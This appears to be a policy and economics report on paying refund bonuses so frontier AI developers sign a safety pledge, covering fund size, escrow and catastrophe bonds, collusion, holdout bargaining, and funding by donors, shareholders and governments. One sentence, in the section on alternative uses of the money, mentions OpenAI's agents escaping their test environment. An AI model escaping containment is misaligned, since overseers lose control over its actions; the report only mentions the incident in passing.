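A reasonable range for e is therefore $20 million to $2 billion per developer. The $1 billion assumed in the earlier examples is half the upper limit. A funder that wants to be fairly sure of covering the cost should plan for about $2 billion per developer, but could offer less to those that are not about to raise money.

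## Building the fund: how much it holds and when it pays

A pledge that needs K signatures fails only if K − 1 or fewer developers sign it, so the fund never owes more than (K − 1) × F, however many developers the funder invites. With five developers, the fund owes at most four bonuses if all five must sign, and at most three if only four must sign.

*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* lists four small campaigns that tried refund bonuses, one of which failed by a single pledge. A writer offered to review a book if ten people each pledged $25, and nine did. Falling one pledge short is the most expensive outcome for the person offering the bonuses.

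The table applies the formula to the three invented pledges from the earlier bonus examples. Sums are in billions of dollars. In every row, complying costs a developer 50 and signing costs it 1.

| Pledge | Refund bonus | Most the fund can owe | Chance that the pledge takes effect | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must sign, V = 60 | Just over 1 | About 4 | 100% | 0 |
| All five must sign, V = 30 | 22 | 88 | 42% | 46 |
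| Four of five must sign, V = 60, G = 20 | 165 | 495 | 76% | 110 |

The last two columns assume that every developer signs with the same probability. If the developers can predict who will refuse, the averages change a lot. When V is 30, four developers sign and one refuses, so the funder pays the full $88 billion every time. When only four signatures are needed, four developers also sign and one stays out, but the funder pays nothing.

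Mistakes can also cost the funder money. If each developer in the first row had a 90 percent chance of signing, rather than being certain to sign, the average payout would be about $1.5 billion. At 99 percent, it would be $0.2 billion.

A funder that offers both refund bonuses and success payments needs to hold only the larger of the two totals, because it will never owe both. When V is 30, the success payments that make signing a dominant strategy total about $105 billion and the refund bonuses total about $4 billion, so about $105 billion is enough.

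With five developers and a unanimity rule, a funder would need about $8 billion to cover the cautious estimate of the cost of signing, $2 billion per developer.

### What it costs to keep the money ready

Developers will want to see the maximum amount in the fund before they sign. Keeping that much available costs money every year, even if no bonus ever falls due.

The simplest method is escrow, in which an independent party holds the cash and releases it only on agreed terms. The money can still earn interest. The US government sold eight-week Treasury bills, a form of short-term government debt, at a yield of 4.12 percent in late November, according to 东方财富网's *美国四周国库券中标收益率4.115% 美国八周国库券中标收益率4.120%* (2026). At that rate, $4 billion would earn $165 million a year. A funder that could have earned 8 percent elsewhere would give up about $155 million a year, or $24 million over an eight-week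 signing period.

These figures change with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that markets fully expected a quarter-point rise on December 9. That rise would add about $10 million a year to the interest. A Treasury bill fund would be easier to manage but would pay slightly less. According to Mauck's *The Fed Held Rates* (2026), BlackRock's main Treasury bill fund yielded 3.83 percent in early November.

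A funder with plenty of assets but little cash could ask a bank to guarantee the bonuses. The bank would pay the developers if the funder did not, and then collect from the funder. Its fee would depend on how reliable it thought the funder was. If the fee were 1 percent a year, a $4 billion guarantee would cost $40 million a year. A government guarantee would tie up no cash, but developers might doubt that a later government would honor it unless the legislature had already approved the spending.

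With escrow or a bank guarantee, the funder still loses the money if the pledge fails. A catastrophe bond passes that loss to investors. They put up their money at the start, and a company created for the purpose holds it in safe assets. They receive the interest on those assets plus a premium from the bond's sponsor. If a specified event occurs, such as a severe hurricane, they lose some or all of their capital. Otherwise they get it back. For a safety pledge, the event would be the deadline passing with too few signatures, and the investors' capital would pay the bonuses.

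AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for disasters caused by AI, with the developers as sponsors. Its guess is that a sponsor would pay 10 to 14 percent a year for an expected loss of 2 percent, because investors would not know how to judge the risk. Ordinary catastrophe bonds are much cheaper, with an average premium of 5.05 percent for an expected loss of 2.50 percent at the end of August, according to the trade publication Artemis (2026). By October, premiums were at their lowest since 2017 (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026).

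The next table compares the cost of having $4 billion ready for a year.

| Method | Yearly cost | Who loses the $4 billion if four sign and one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | $155 million | The funder |
| Bank guarantee, at an assumed 1% | $40 million | The funder |
| Catastrophe bond at August's average premium | $202 million | Investors |
| Catastrophe bond at AI Frontiers' guess | $400 million to $560 million | Investors |

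The figures in the bond rows are probably too low, because they assume an expected loss of 2 or 2.5 percent and a new kind of pledge could easily be riskier. Suppose the pledge has a 10 percent chance of failing with the full $4 billion due. A funder who keeps cash in escrow for a year would lose an average of $400 million in bonuses, plus the $155 million. Investors who wanted twice their expected loss, roughly the ratio in August, would charge $800 million. At that ratio, the bond is cheaper on average only if the chance of failure is below about 4 percent, or below 0.6 percent if the signing period lasts eight weeks.

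Few investors would be so confident about an untried kind of pledge. A prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, had given the book review a 90 percent chance of reaching its target. A funder that could not afford to lose $4 billion might still prefer the bond, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though it costs more than their average loss.

The market is also too small for the larger funds. In the second quarter of 2026, the busiest ever, sponsors issued $11.3 billion of catastrophe bonds in 48 deals, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The average deal was about $235 million, and a $4 billion bond would be 17 times as large. An $88 billion fund would be larger than the whole market. Outstanding bonds totaled $61.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bond ILS Market Report Q4 2025* (2026), and in *Cat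 bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*, Willard (2026) reported a forecast that the total would soon exceed $70 billion.

If the funder has the cash, putting it in escrow is the best choice for a fund of a few billion dollars and a short signing period. Escrow costs little, and developers can easily check that the money is there.

### What the contract has to settle

The contract needs a deadline, specified to the hour, after which no signature counts, and the funder should not be able to extend it. Otherwise, a funder whose pledge was failing could keep the offer open indefinitely and never pay.

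It must also name the invited developers and cover their parent companies and subsidiaries. Otherwise a developer could sign through a small subsidiary, collect the bonus if the pledge failed, and go on training models elsewhere in the company if it succeeded. Mergers need a rule too, because if two of five developers merged and the threshold stayed at four, the pledge would need all four remaining companies to sign.

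A signature should count only if the company's board has approved it without conditions and the company cannot withdraw it before the deadline. The approved text must contain the whole restraint, including how long it lasts and who checks compliance. If the developers negotiated those details afterwards, a signer that disliked the pledge could stall the talks.

If the threshold is not met, the funder should not persuade the willing signers to slow down anyway. One of the four small campaigns asked a website's users to contribute play money toward a dark color scheme. It fell short of its target, but the site added the dark scheme anyway. Users who had refused to contribute lost nothing, and would have less reason to contribute next time.

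The fund should pay the bonus only if too few parties sign the pledge, not if the pledge takes effect and later collapses. If it paid in both cases, one signer could break the pledge and leave the funder owing bonuses to all the other signers.

Neither the funder nor the developers should judge whether the threshold was met, because the funder saves money if it was and the signers collect money if it was not. AI Frontiers describes a similar choice for catastrophe bonds between waiting for a court ruling, which is accurate but slow, and using a measurable event, which allows quick payment but may be hard to define. A count of signatures on a fixed date is easy to define, so an independent trustee could usually pay within weeks. The difficult disputes would be about whether a signature was valid. If that signature decided the outcome, the trustee would have to hold all the bonuses until an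 arbitrator ruled.

The contract should also specify what happens if all five developers sign and an antitrust authority then blocks the pledge. If that counts as a failure, the funder owes five bonuses instead of four and needs a larger fund.

### Signing in the hope of failure

A developer that dislikes the pledge may sign to collect the bonus because it expects someone else to refuse. The best protection is to keep the bonus just above the cost of signing, so that the developer would earn almost nothing this way and would risk being bound by a pledge it does not want. If the bonus were $22 billion and signing cost $1 billion, the developer would earn $21 billion when someone else refused.

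*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* argues that such speculators help, because their pledges move a struggling campaign closer to its target. They would also help a safety pledge if signatures are binding, because a developer that signed as a gamble must still comply if all the others sign.

A uniform bonus makes the gamble more attractive to some developers than to others. If the funder offers everyone $2 billion to cover the highest likely cost of signing, a developer whose cost is $20 million stands to make $1.98 billion from a failed pledge. Scaling bonuses to company size would not reliably fix this, because size is a poor guide to the cost of signing.

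Suppose the funder invites Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft, requires all four to sign, and offers each a bonus of 0.1 percent of its value. If OpenAI is worth the $1.5 trillion it was seeking, the bonuses are $1.75 billion for Anthropic, $1.5 billion for OpenAI, $1.95 billion for SpaceX and $3.8 billion for Microsoft. The most the fund can owe is the sum of the three largest, $7.5 billion. Half of that would go to Microsoft, mainly because of products that have little to do with new AI models. A flat bonus of $2 billion each would cost at most $6 billion.

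Counting only a quarter of Microsoft's value would lower the maximum to $5.2 billion. But the funder and Microsoft would then have to agree on how much of the company depends on new models, and Microsoft would gain by exaggerating that share.

### Secret deals between developers

Developers can also agree that one of them will refuse and then share the bonuses. Under a unanimity rule with N developers, this pays the group better than a successful pledge if:

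(N − 1) × (F − e) > N × (V − S − e)

When V is 60, a successful pledge is worth $9 billion to each of the five developers after all costs. They would gain by colluding only if the bonus exceeded $12.25 billion, and the bonus they need is less than a tenth of that. When V is 30 and the bonus is $22 billion, the four signers clear $84 billion in total, or $16.8 billion per developer if all five share it equally, whereas each developer would lose $21 billion from a successful pledge.

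The pledge that needs only four signatures is also vulnerable, even though every developer would gain from it. It would fail if two developers refused, and the other three would then clear $492 billion. If it took effect with four signers, all five developers, including the one that didn't sign, would gain only $116 billion in total.

The contract can ban such deals and make signers repay the bonus if one is discovered. But a payment to the developer that refused might come a year later, disguised as a generous contract for computing power. The funder could instead reward the first company to report a deal. If each company expected $16.8 billion from colluding, a $20 billion reward would tempt any of them to report the deal, and the funder could pay it from the $88 billion it no longer owed. However, companies might set up a deal just to report it. Setting the bonus close to the cost of signing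 removes the motive to collude, so the funder doesn't need to detect deals.

### The last developer to sign

A large refund bonus strengthens the bargaining position of the last developer to sign. Once four of five developers have signed a pledge that needs all five, the fifth can ask for more money, because if it refuses to sign, the funder loses the pledge and owes four bonuses. If those bonuses total $88 billion, even a funder that cared nothing about safety would rather pay the fifth developer $50 billion than have it refuse. If each bonus is just over $1 billion, the funder has only about $4 billion to lose besides the pledge itself.

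If developers expect the funder to give in, each will want to pledge last. People in the small campaigns also tended to wait. In the successful one, which raised $300 for a voting-reform charity, the last three of 20 donors pledged in the final half hour.

If the trustee keeps the signatures sealed and opens them together after the deadline, no developer can know that it is last. The funder can also promise equal terms, so that any extra payment to one signer must also be made to each of the others. When V is 30, a success payment of $22 billion would persuade the fifth developer to sign. Under equal terms, this would cost the funder $110 billion, compared with the $88 billion it would owe if the pledge failed. The funder would then agree only if the pledge was worth more to it than the $22 billion difference.

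An early-signer bonus more directly discourages waiting, and in laboratory experiments it brought contributions forward. It should be added to the ordinary bonus rather than replace it, because a developer that missed the early date would otherwise have no protection if the pledge failed. Adding $0.5 billion for signing in the first two weeks to an ordinary bonus of $1.1 billion raises the most the fund could owe from $4.4 billion to $6.4 billion.

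Early signatures help most if hesitant developers hear about them, but publishing the names would show the last signer how much bargaining power it had. The trustee might announce only that at least three developers had signed, which would reassure the hesitant ones without revealing that only one signature was missing.

### Terms too weak to matter

The funder pays nothing if the pledge takes effect, so it can protect its money by asking developers for very little. If it asked for a published safety framework instead of a six-month pause, for example, developers would almost certainly sign, and the funder could still present the agreement as historic. A bank that guaranteed the bonuses, or investors in a catastrophe bond, would also favor weak terms, because they lose money only if the pledge fails.

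Sealed signatures and equal terms don't help here, because everyone wants to sign. The funder should settle the text before it raises money from anyone who profits if the pledge succeeds, and leave the drafting to people with no stake in the fund. The drafters could begin by listing what each invited developer already does, and reject any draft that most of the developers already meet. If the funder weakens the terms after signing has begun, the contract should treat the original pledge as failed and pay those who had signed it.

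These rules make weak terms harder to pass off as strong ones, but they also make failure more likely. A funder unwilling to risk paying the bonuses should not offer them for an ambitious pledge.

### Deposits

The funder could require each developer to pay a deposit when it signs. The developer would get the deposit back if the pledge failed or if it kept the pledge for the agreed period, and would lose it if it broke the pledge. This discourages a developer from signing, waiting for its rivals to slow down and then carrying on as before. It does not discourage a developer from signing in the hope that the pledge fails, because the developer would then get its deposit back.

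To deter cheating, the deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating. A developer that secretly ignored the pledge might save the $50 billion cost of complying and win $20 billion of business from its rivals. Even if auditors were certain to catch it, the deposit would have to exceed $70 billion. If they caught only half of violations, it would have to exceed $140 billion. Developers are unlikely to hand over that much.

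Deposits are more practical for cheap pledges that are easy to check. Outside audits cost a developer perhaps $1 billion in present value, and everyone would know at once if the developer locked the auditors out. A $2 billion deposit should be enough. If the deposit earned Treasury-bill interest and the developer could otherwise make 8 percent, it would cost the developer about $12 million over an eight-week signing period. The funder would have to raise the refund bonus by the same amount.

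## Whether philanthropists and shareholders could pay

Private donors could afford the refund bonuses for a pledge that every developer wants. With five developers and a unanimity rule, the fund would need about $4 billion, or $8 billion on the cautious estimate of what signing costs. A pledge that developers dislike would be much harder to fund. The earlier example required about $105 billion in success payments, more than twice what all the new AI donors might give in a year. Shareholders have more money than donors but are less free to spend it this way.

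### What donors give, promise and own

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was an early funder of AI safety. It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 and had given about $7 billion in its history (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Roughly half of the 2026 total was a one-off $1 billion for global health charities (The Next Web, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*). Searches found no separate figure for its AI grants, but it must be well under $1 billion, because the other half also pays for farm animal welfare and other causes. Even a $4 billion fund would take Coefficient's entire budget for two years at the 2026 rate.

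The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about 26 percent of OpenAI and appoints its board, is far richer. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in March that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, jobs, community programs and what it calls AI resilience (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Some of that money counts toward an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. An $8 billion bonus fund would use about a third of that commitment, and the safety of AI models is only one of three topics the foundation lists under resilience.

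In October 2025 the foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion, based on a valuation of $500 billion for the whole company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) still gave the $130 billion figure a year later. At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake comes to about $220 billion. At the $1.5 trillion that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, it would be $390 billion, or somewhat less if new share sales have diluted the stake.

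Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion, using an estimate that each founder owned 1.8 percent of a company then worth $380 billion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put Anthropic at $1.5 trillion after its shares began trading in November. (The $1.75 trillion used earlier to estimate the cost of a pledge probably also counts stock options and similar rights.) At $1.5 trillion, the pledges are worth about $150 billion, although later share sales will have slightly reduced each founder's percentage.

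Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new public benefit fund if its stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

The table separates what these donors give each year from what they have promised and what they own.

| Donor | Yearly grants | Promised | Value of the wealth behind it |
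|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2 billion in 2026, for all causes | No fixed sum | About $10 billion (Moskovitz's fortune) |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | $25 billion | $220 billion to $390 billion |
| Anthropic's co-founders | No published figure | 80% of their wealth | About $150 billion |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | None yet | 5% of Anthropic's shares | $75 billion |
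| Anthropic's employees | No published figure | No published total | Unknown |

The Economist estimated in 2026 that pledged giving totaled $430 billion. Searches did not find the calculation behind that figure, but Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published a similar estimate of $370 billion in May, and its parts are easier to check. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* quotes the largest part, $220 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, which leaves about $150 billion from Anthropic's founders and employees. At more recent valuations, and with Anthropic's new fund included, the total is between $445 billion and $615 billion, excluding Anthropic's employees.

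Very little of this will be available in any one year. Ransohoff assumed that donors would pay out 10 percent annually, or $37 billion. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, donations from the $370 billion would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year for all causes combined, which is less than an $8 billion bonus fund would require.

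### Turning shares into cash

Most of this wealth is in shares of the developers, and the owners cannot sell all of them yet. After a company first lists its shares, a lock-up agreement usually stops insiders from selling for some months. Anthropic's agreement releases shares in stages, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Up to 315 million shares held by employees, officers and directors other than the founders became available on the first day of trading. About 1.3 billion more follow between December 15 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion after the company reports its annual results.

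This market could absorb the share sales needed for an $8 billion fund. At the November 20 closing price of $88.30, a donor would have to sell about 91 million shares, roughly a tenth of the number traded on the first day. Success payments of $105 billion would require selling about 1.2 billion shares, more than Anthropic and its early investors sold in the offering. Selling that many at once would almost certainly lower the price.

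OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its foundation would have to find a private buyer. In November OpenAI was raising $30 billion from such buyers, and some of them might well have bought another $8 billion of shares from the foundation.

Prices can also fall before a donor sells. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 the next day, a drop of 21 percent. If a donor had set aside $8 billion of shares at the opening price to back a bonus fund, those shares would have been worth $6.3 billion a day later. The Next Web similarly argues that an AI crash would shrink the budget of the whole AI safety field, because so much of its future money depends on AI companies' share prices.

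This danger is greater for success payments than for refund bonuses, because success payments fall due when the pledge may be lowering the developers' share prices. In either case, the donor can avoid the problem by selling the shares and putting the cash in escrow before inviting anyone to sign. A donor that wanted to keep the shares could instead set aside $16 billion of them to back $8 billion of bonuses, which would still cover the bonuses if the share price fell by up to half.

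The founders' promises are weaker backing than shares in escrow, because the 80 percent pledge is apparently not legally binding. David Callahan, who edits the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little early on, although he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. The founders are also busy, but a bonus fund would take less of their time because it needs one large decision instead of hundreds of small grants.

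Employees' donations are harder to reverse. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching program, which offered early hires three donated shares for each one they gave, according to Olson. Many such donations go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let donors take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. American donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out only about a quarter of it each year, according to a critical commentary in Fortune (2026). In principle, then, there is plenty of idle money.

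Money in a donor-advised fund would be awkward to use for refund bonuses. US tax law penalizes a payment from such a fund to a business unless the payment serves a charitable purpose and the charity monitors how the business spends it. Private foundations face similar rules. A bonus that a trillion-dollar company can spend as it likes fits these rules badly. The charity could argue that it was buying the company's signature on the pledge, much as it might buy advertising for a public health campaign, but it would want the tax authority's opinion first. Anthropic set up its public benefit fund as an ordinary company rather than a charity, partly to have more freedom in how it gives. Money already in a charitable account usually can't be moved into a company like that.

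### When the donor owns part of a developer

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation promises a $2 billion refund bonus to each of five developers, including OpenAI. If another company refuses to sign the pledge and OpenAI collects its bonus, the foundation gets back about $0.5 billion through its 26 percent stake. The other $1.5 billion or so benefits OpenAI's other shareholders, who are not a charitable cause. The payment would also be hard to explain, since the foundation already appoints OpenAI's directors and could choose people who favor signing.

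The foundation would do better to offer the bonuses only to OpenAI's four rivals. If they signed and OpenAI refused, the foundation would owe them $8 billion. That risk would make OpenAI's willingness to sign more believable than any statement from its chief executive. If one of the rivals refused instead, the foundation would owe the other three $6 billion. Anthropic could make the same kind of offer through its wholly owned public benefit fund, putting its own shareholders' money at risk.

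Antitrust lawyers would scrutinize a company, or a foundation that controls one, paying its competitors to agree to slow down. Some competitors might also suspect a trick, especially if the leading company's owners were paying for a pause that preserved its lead. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other charities already doubted the foundation's independence from OpenAI.

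Coefficient Giving has less of a conflict, because its money comes mainly from Facebook shares. But Anthropic's donors like it, and when Smith asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger denied it. Other developers might also hesitate to take Coefficient's money for political reasons, because the Trump White House has attacked effective altruism, and both Coefficient and Anthropic's founders have had close ties to that movement. A group of donors linked to several companies, or to none, would look more neutral.

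Whoever funds the bonuses should probably not choose or pay the people who check compliance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. A pledge that relied on METR for audits would need to keep those audits separate from a bonus fund financed with founders' shares.

A pause would also cost these donors money by lowering the value of their shares. If OpenAI is worth $1.5 trillion, the earlier formula implies that a six-month pause would take about $18 billion off the foundation's $390 billion stake. This is more than twice the most that the foundation could owe under an $8 billion bonus fund. The pledges of Anthropic's founders would lose about $7 billion in value. Donors who hold shares in the developers would therefore give up much more by agreeing to a long pause than by paying for the bonus fund.

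### What else the money could do

Nobody can grant money to anyone else while it sits in escrow. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose staff later helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. Eight billion dollars would pay for more than 200 grants of that size. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety work would not exist without philanthropy, so losing the money permanently would matter.

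If the pledge takes effect, the donor gets all of the money back and can make the same grants a few weeks later. By the earlier estimate, holding $8 billion in escrow for eight weeks would cost about $48 million in forgone returns, a little more than one grant to Redwood. That looks like a good bargain for a donor that is confident every developer will sign.

A less confident donor has to account for the bonuses it might have to pay. If each of five developers had a 90 percent chance of signing, the average payout on bonuses of $2 billion each would be about $3.1 billion, or some 85 grants the size of Redwood's. At 99 percent, it would be about $0.4 billion, or 11 grants. Few donors could tell in advance which case they were in, because that depends on how many developers really want the pledge. Asking the developers privately would be worth far more than it cost.

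Large endowments lose less by waiting than small ones. The OpenAI Foundation holds over $200 billion and plans to spend about $1 billion in a year, so almost all its wealth would not reach grantees that year anyway. It could back an $8 billion fund without canceling any grant it has announced, as long as it could turn some of its shares into cash. Coefficient would have to stop most of its work to do the same.

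Funders would not get success payments back. At $105 billion, these payments would use up most of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, even at November's prices. Donors who wanted to fund an unpopular restraint would have to decide that it was worth more than everything else they had planned to do.

### Why owners of the whole market might want a pledge

A pension fund or an index fund owns small pieces of thousands of companies. If one developer increases its profits by taking a risk that could damage the rest of the economy, the fund gains on its shares in that developer but may lose more on its other shares. Robert Hansen and John Lott argued more generally in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* (1996) that shareholders with broad portfolios do not want each company to maximize its own value if this harms the other companies they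 own.

An invented example shows how the argument would apply to a safety pledge. A fund owns 5 percent of every listed company. Complying with the pledge costs each of five developers $50 billion, so the fund's shares in them lose $12.5 billion in total. All other listed companies together are worth $100 trillion, and the pledge lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would halve their value. On average, this is worth $500 billion to those companies and $25 billion to the fund, for a net gain to the fund of $12.5 billion. Someone who owned shares in only one of the developers would mostly bear the loss.

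The result depends heavily on how much the pledge lowers the chance of disaster. If it lowered it by half a percentage point, the fund would only break even. The fund also owns banks, drug companies and manufacturers that hope to profit from better AI, and a long pause would delay those profits. If the delay reduced these companies' value by just 0.25 percent, it would eliminate the fund's whole gain, even with the larger reduction in risk. The argument is therefore stronger for audits and short delays, which cost the rest of the economy almost nothing, than for a pause of many months.

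Index funds own only a modest share of the newest developers. Anthropic's public offering covered about 8.4 percent of the company, and OpenAI is still private. A small stake gives a typical fund more interest in restraint, because it would lose less if profits at those two companies fell, but also less influence over them.

### What the research on common ownership found

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold large stakes in several competing companies. The best-known evidence that this changes companies' behavior comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices across American routes and estimated that prices were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been if the airlines had had separate owners. As one test, they used the asset manager BlackRock's purchase of a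 large rival in 2009, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air fares.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone dispute the finding in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The earlier study's measure combines who owns each airline with how much of each route the airline serves. Dennis and colleagues found that the measure's link with prices came from the airlines' market shares rather than from their owners. The results also depended on assumptions about who controls an airline during bankruptcy.

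In a second test, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson estimated how breakfast cereal makers would set prices if they took their shareholders' other holdings into account. Doing so would have changed prices substantially, but actual prices were consistent with each company maximizing only its own profits.

If common owners do soften competition, they may do so without giving managers any instructions. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and colleagues found in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023) that where companies share more owners, top managers' pay depends less on their own company's performance. Managers with weaker incentives have less reason to compete hard for customers. This mechanism would probably have little effect at frontier developers, where founders hold shares worth many billions of dollars, so the design of their pay hardly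 matters to them.

All of this research concerns ordinary competition rather than disasters, and researchers disagree even about competition. It gives little reason to expect index funds to organize a safety pledge, because the effect its supporters describe is passive. An airline's owners did not have to meet, agree on a text or pay anyone for this effect to occur. A pledge would require investors to do all three, and so far they have left most decisions to the companies' managers.

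### Whether funds could pay, and what they could do instead

In the invented example, a fund that gained $12.5 billion from a successful pledge could reasonably risk up to $8 billion in refund bonuses that it expected never to pay. It could not cover $105 billion in success payments by itself. Ten such funds could cover them together, but each would prefer the other nine to pay, because they would all share the benefit. The developers' shareholders would then have the same free-riding problem that the bonuses were meant to solve among developers.

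The company that manages a fund gains far less than the fund's investors. If it charges fees of 0.1 percent, an extra $12.5 billion of assets brings it $12.5 million a year. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst's *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) similarly argues that index fund managers spend so little on overseeing companies because they pay for any improvement and keep only a tiny part of the gain.

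A fund manager could try to charge the bonuses to the fund, but that money belongs to investors who bought a cheap product that tracks an index. The manager might defend the payment as an investment that would raise the value of the whole portfolio, and the law does not obviously forbid that. But the manager would have to estimate a small change in the chance of a disaster, and a single investor who disagreed could sue. The fund's returns would also fall behind those of a competing fund that had paid nothing. Few managers would accept these risks voluntarily.

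The developers' directors could not easily accept the argument about diversified owners either. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, sued its directors, arguing that most of its owners were diversified and that the company was harming the rest of their portfolios. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that directors owe duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company and need not consider shareholders' other investments. Anthropic's directors have more latitude. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects.

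Voting costs much less than paying bonuses, but outside shareholders have little voting power at most frontier developers. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet also control most of the votes through special classes of shares. Index funds could have substantial influence at Microsoft, where every share has one vote. Elsewhere, a large vote for a pledge would only be advisory, though a founder who wanted to sign might cite it if other investors complained.

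Coordinated pressure also carries a legal risk. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to push down production. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2025. A campaign by the same managers to make AI developers slow down together would look similar, whatever its motive.

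Investors could help most by accepting slightly lower returns. If the buyers in OpenAI's $30 billion funding round had agreed beforehand to pay the same price whether or not OpenAI signed the pledge, they would have removed most of what signing might have cost OpenAI, and the refund bonus could have been far smaller. The buyers would have lost nothing if the pledge had failed. By the formula used earlier, their shares would have been worth about $330 million less if the pledge had taken effect and imposed a six-week delay.

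An index fund already offers something close to this, because it keeps a company's shares for as long as they stay in the index. A fund that picks its own investments could not promise to keep the shares regardless of its clients' interests, but it could say publicly that it would not treat signing the pledge as a reason to sell.

### Investors that are also rivals or suppliers

Some of the developers' largest shareholders are not diversified in this sense. Amazon will own 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent after the November share sales, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At a $1.5 trillion valuation, these stakes are worth about $220 billion and $205 billion. Both companies sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with it, and their Anthropic shares generally carry no votes. For a separate $26 billion sale to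 selected investors, Dina listed Google, Nvidia and AMD as the main buyers, alongside Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC.

A stake in a rival makes staying out of a pledge a little less attractive. If Google refused to sign and took $20 billion worth of business from Anthropic while Anthropic complied, Google's stake in Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion. Google's gain from staying out (G) would drop from $20 billion to $17.3 billion, which is hardly enough to change its decision. The stake would have to be several times larger before the two companies' interests came close to matching. Microsoft holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has more reason than most to want them to stop racing each other, but it also sells its own AI products.

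Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD have a different interest, because they would lose sales if a pledge made everyone train fewer models. Their shares in Anthropic are therefore a poor guide to how they would vote on a pause, even if they had votes. They would have little reason to object to a restraint that didn't reduce spending on chips, such as outside audits.

Suppliers could nevertheless make a pledge cheaper in a way that no other shareholder can, by letting Anthropic delay paying its computing bills. By the earlier estimate, those bills could add $25 billion to the cost of a six-month pause. If Amazon, Google and the other suppliers postponed the payments by six months, they could remove up to that whole amount without handing over any cash. They might recover much of their own loss by renting the idle computers to someone else. The pledge would then have to bar them from renting to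 a developer that had not signed, which could use the extra capacity to train its next model sooner.

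## What governments could offer: cash, contracts and antitrust relief

A government could back $8 billion of refund bonuses without selling shares or closing other programs, which few private donors could do. It can also offer developers government contracts and protection from antitrust lawsuits. For a joint pause, legal protection would probably help more than a larger refund bonus, because most of the legal risk arises when the pledge takes effect, and a refund bonus pays nothing in that case.

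### Two earlier promises of public money

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help pay for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Under this arrangement, called an advance market commitment, drug companies would receive extra money for each dose only once they were supplying a suitable vaccine to poor countries.

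Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the vaccine scheme they helped to design in *Advance Market Commitments*. A company signed a ten-year contract to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the expected need, could collect 15 percent of the fund ($225 million) as a subsidy on its early sales. The designers tied the money to promised capacity because a flat subsidy would have let a company with a small factory collect the whole fund by selling slowly. The funder of a safety pledge could likewise make success payments monthly, as auditors confirm that each developer is complying, instead of paying developers for signing.

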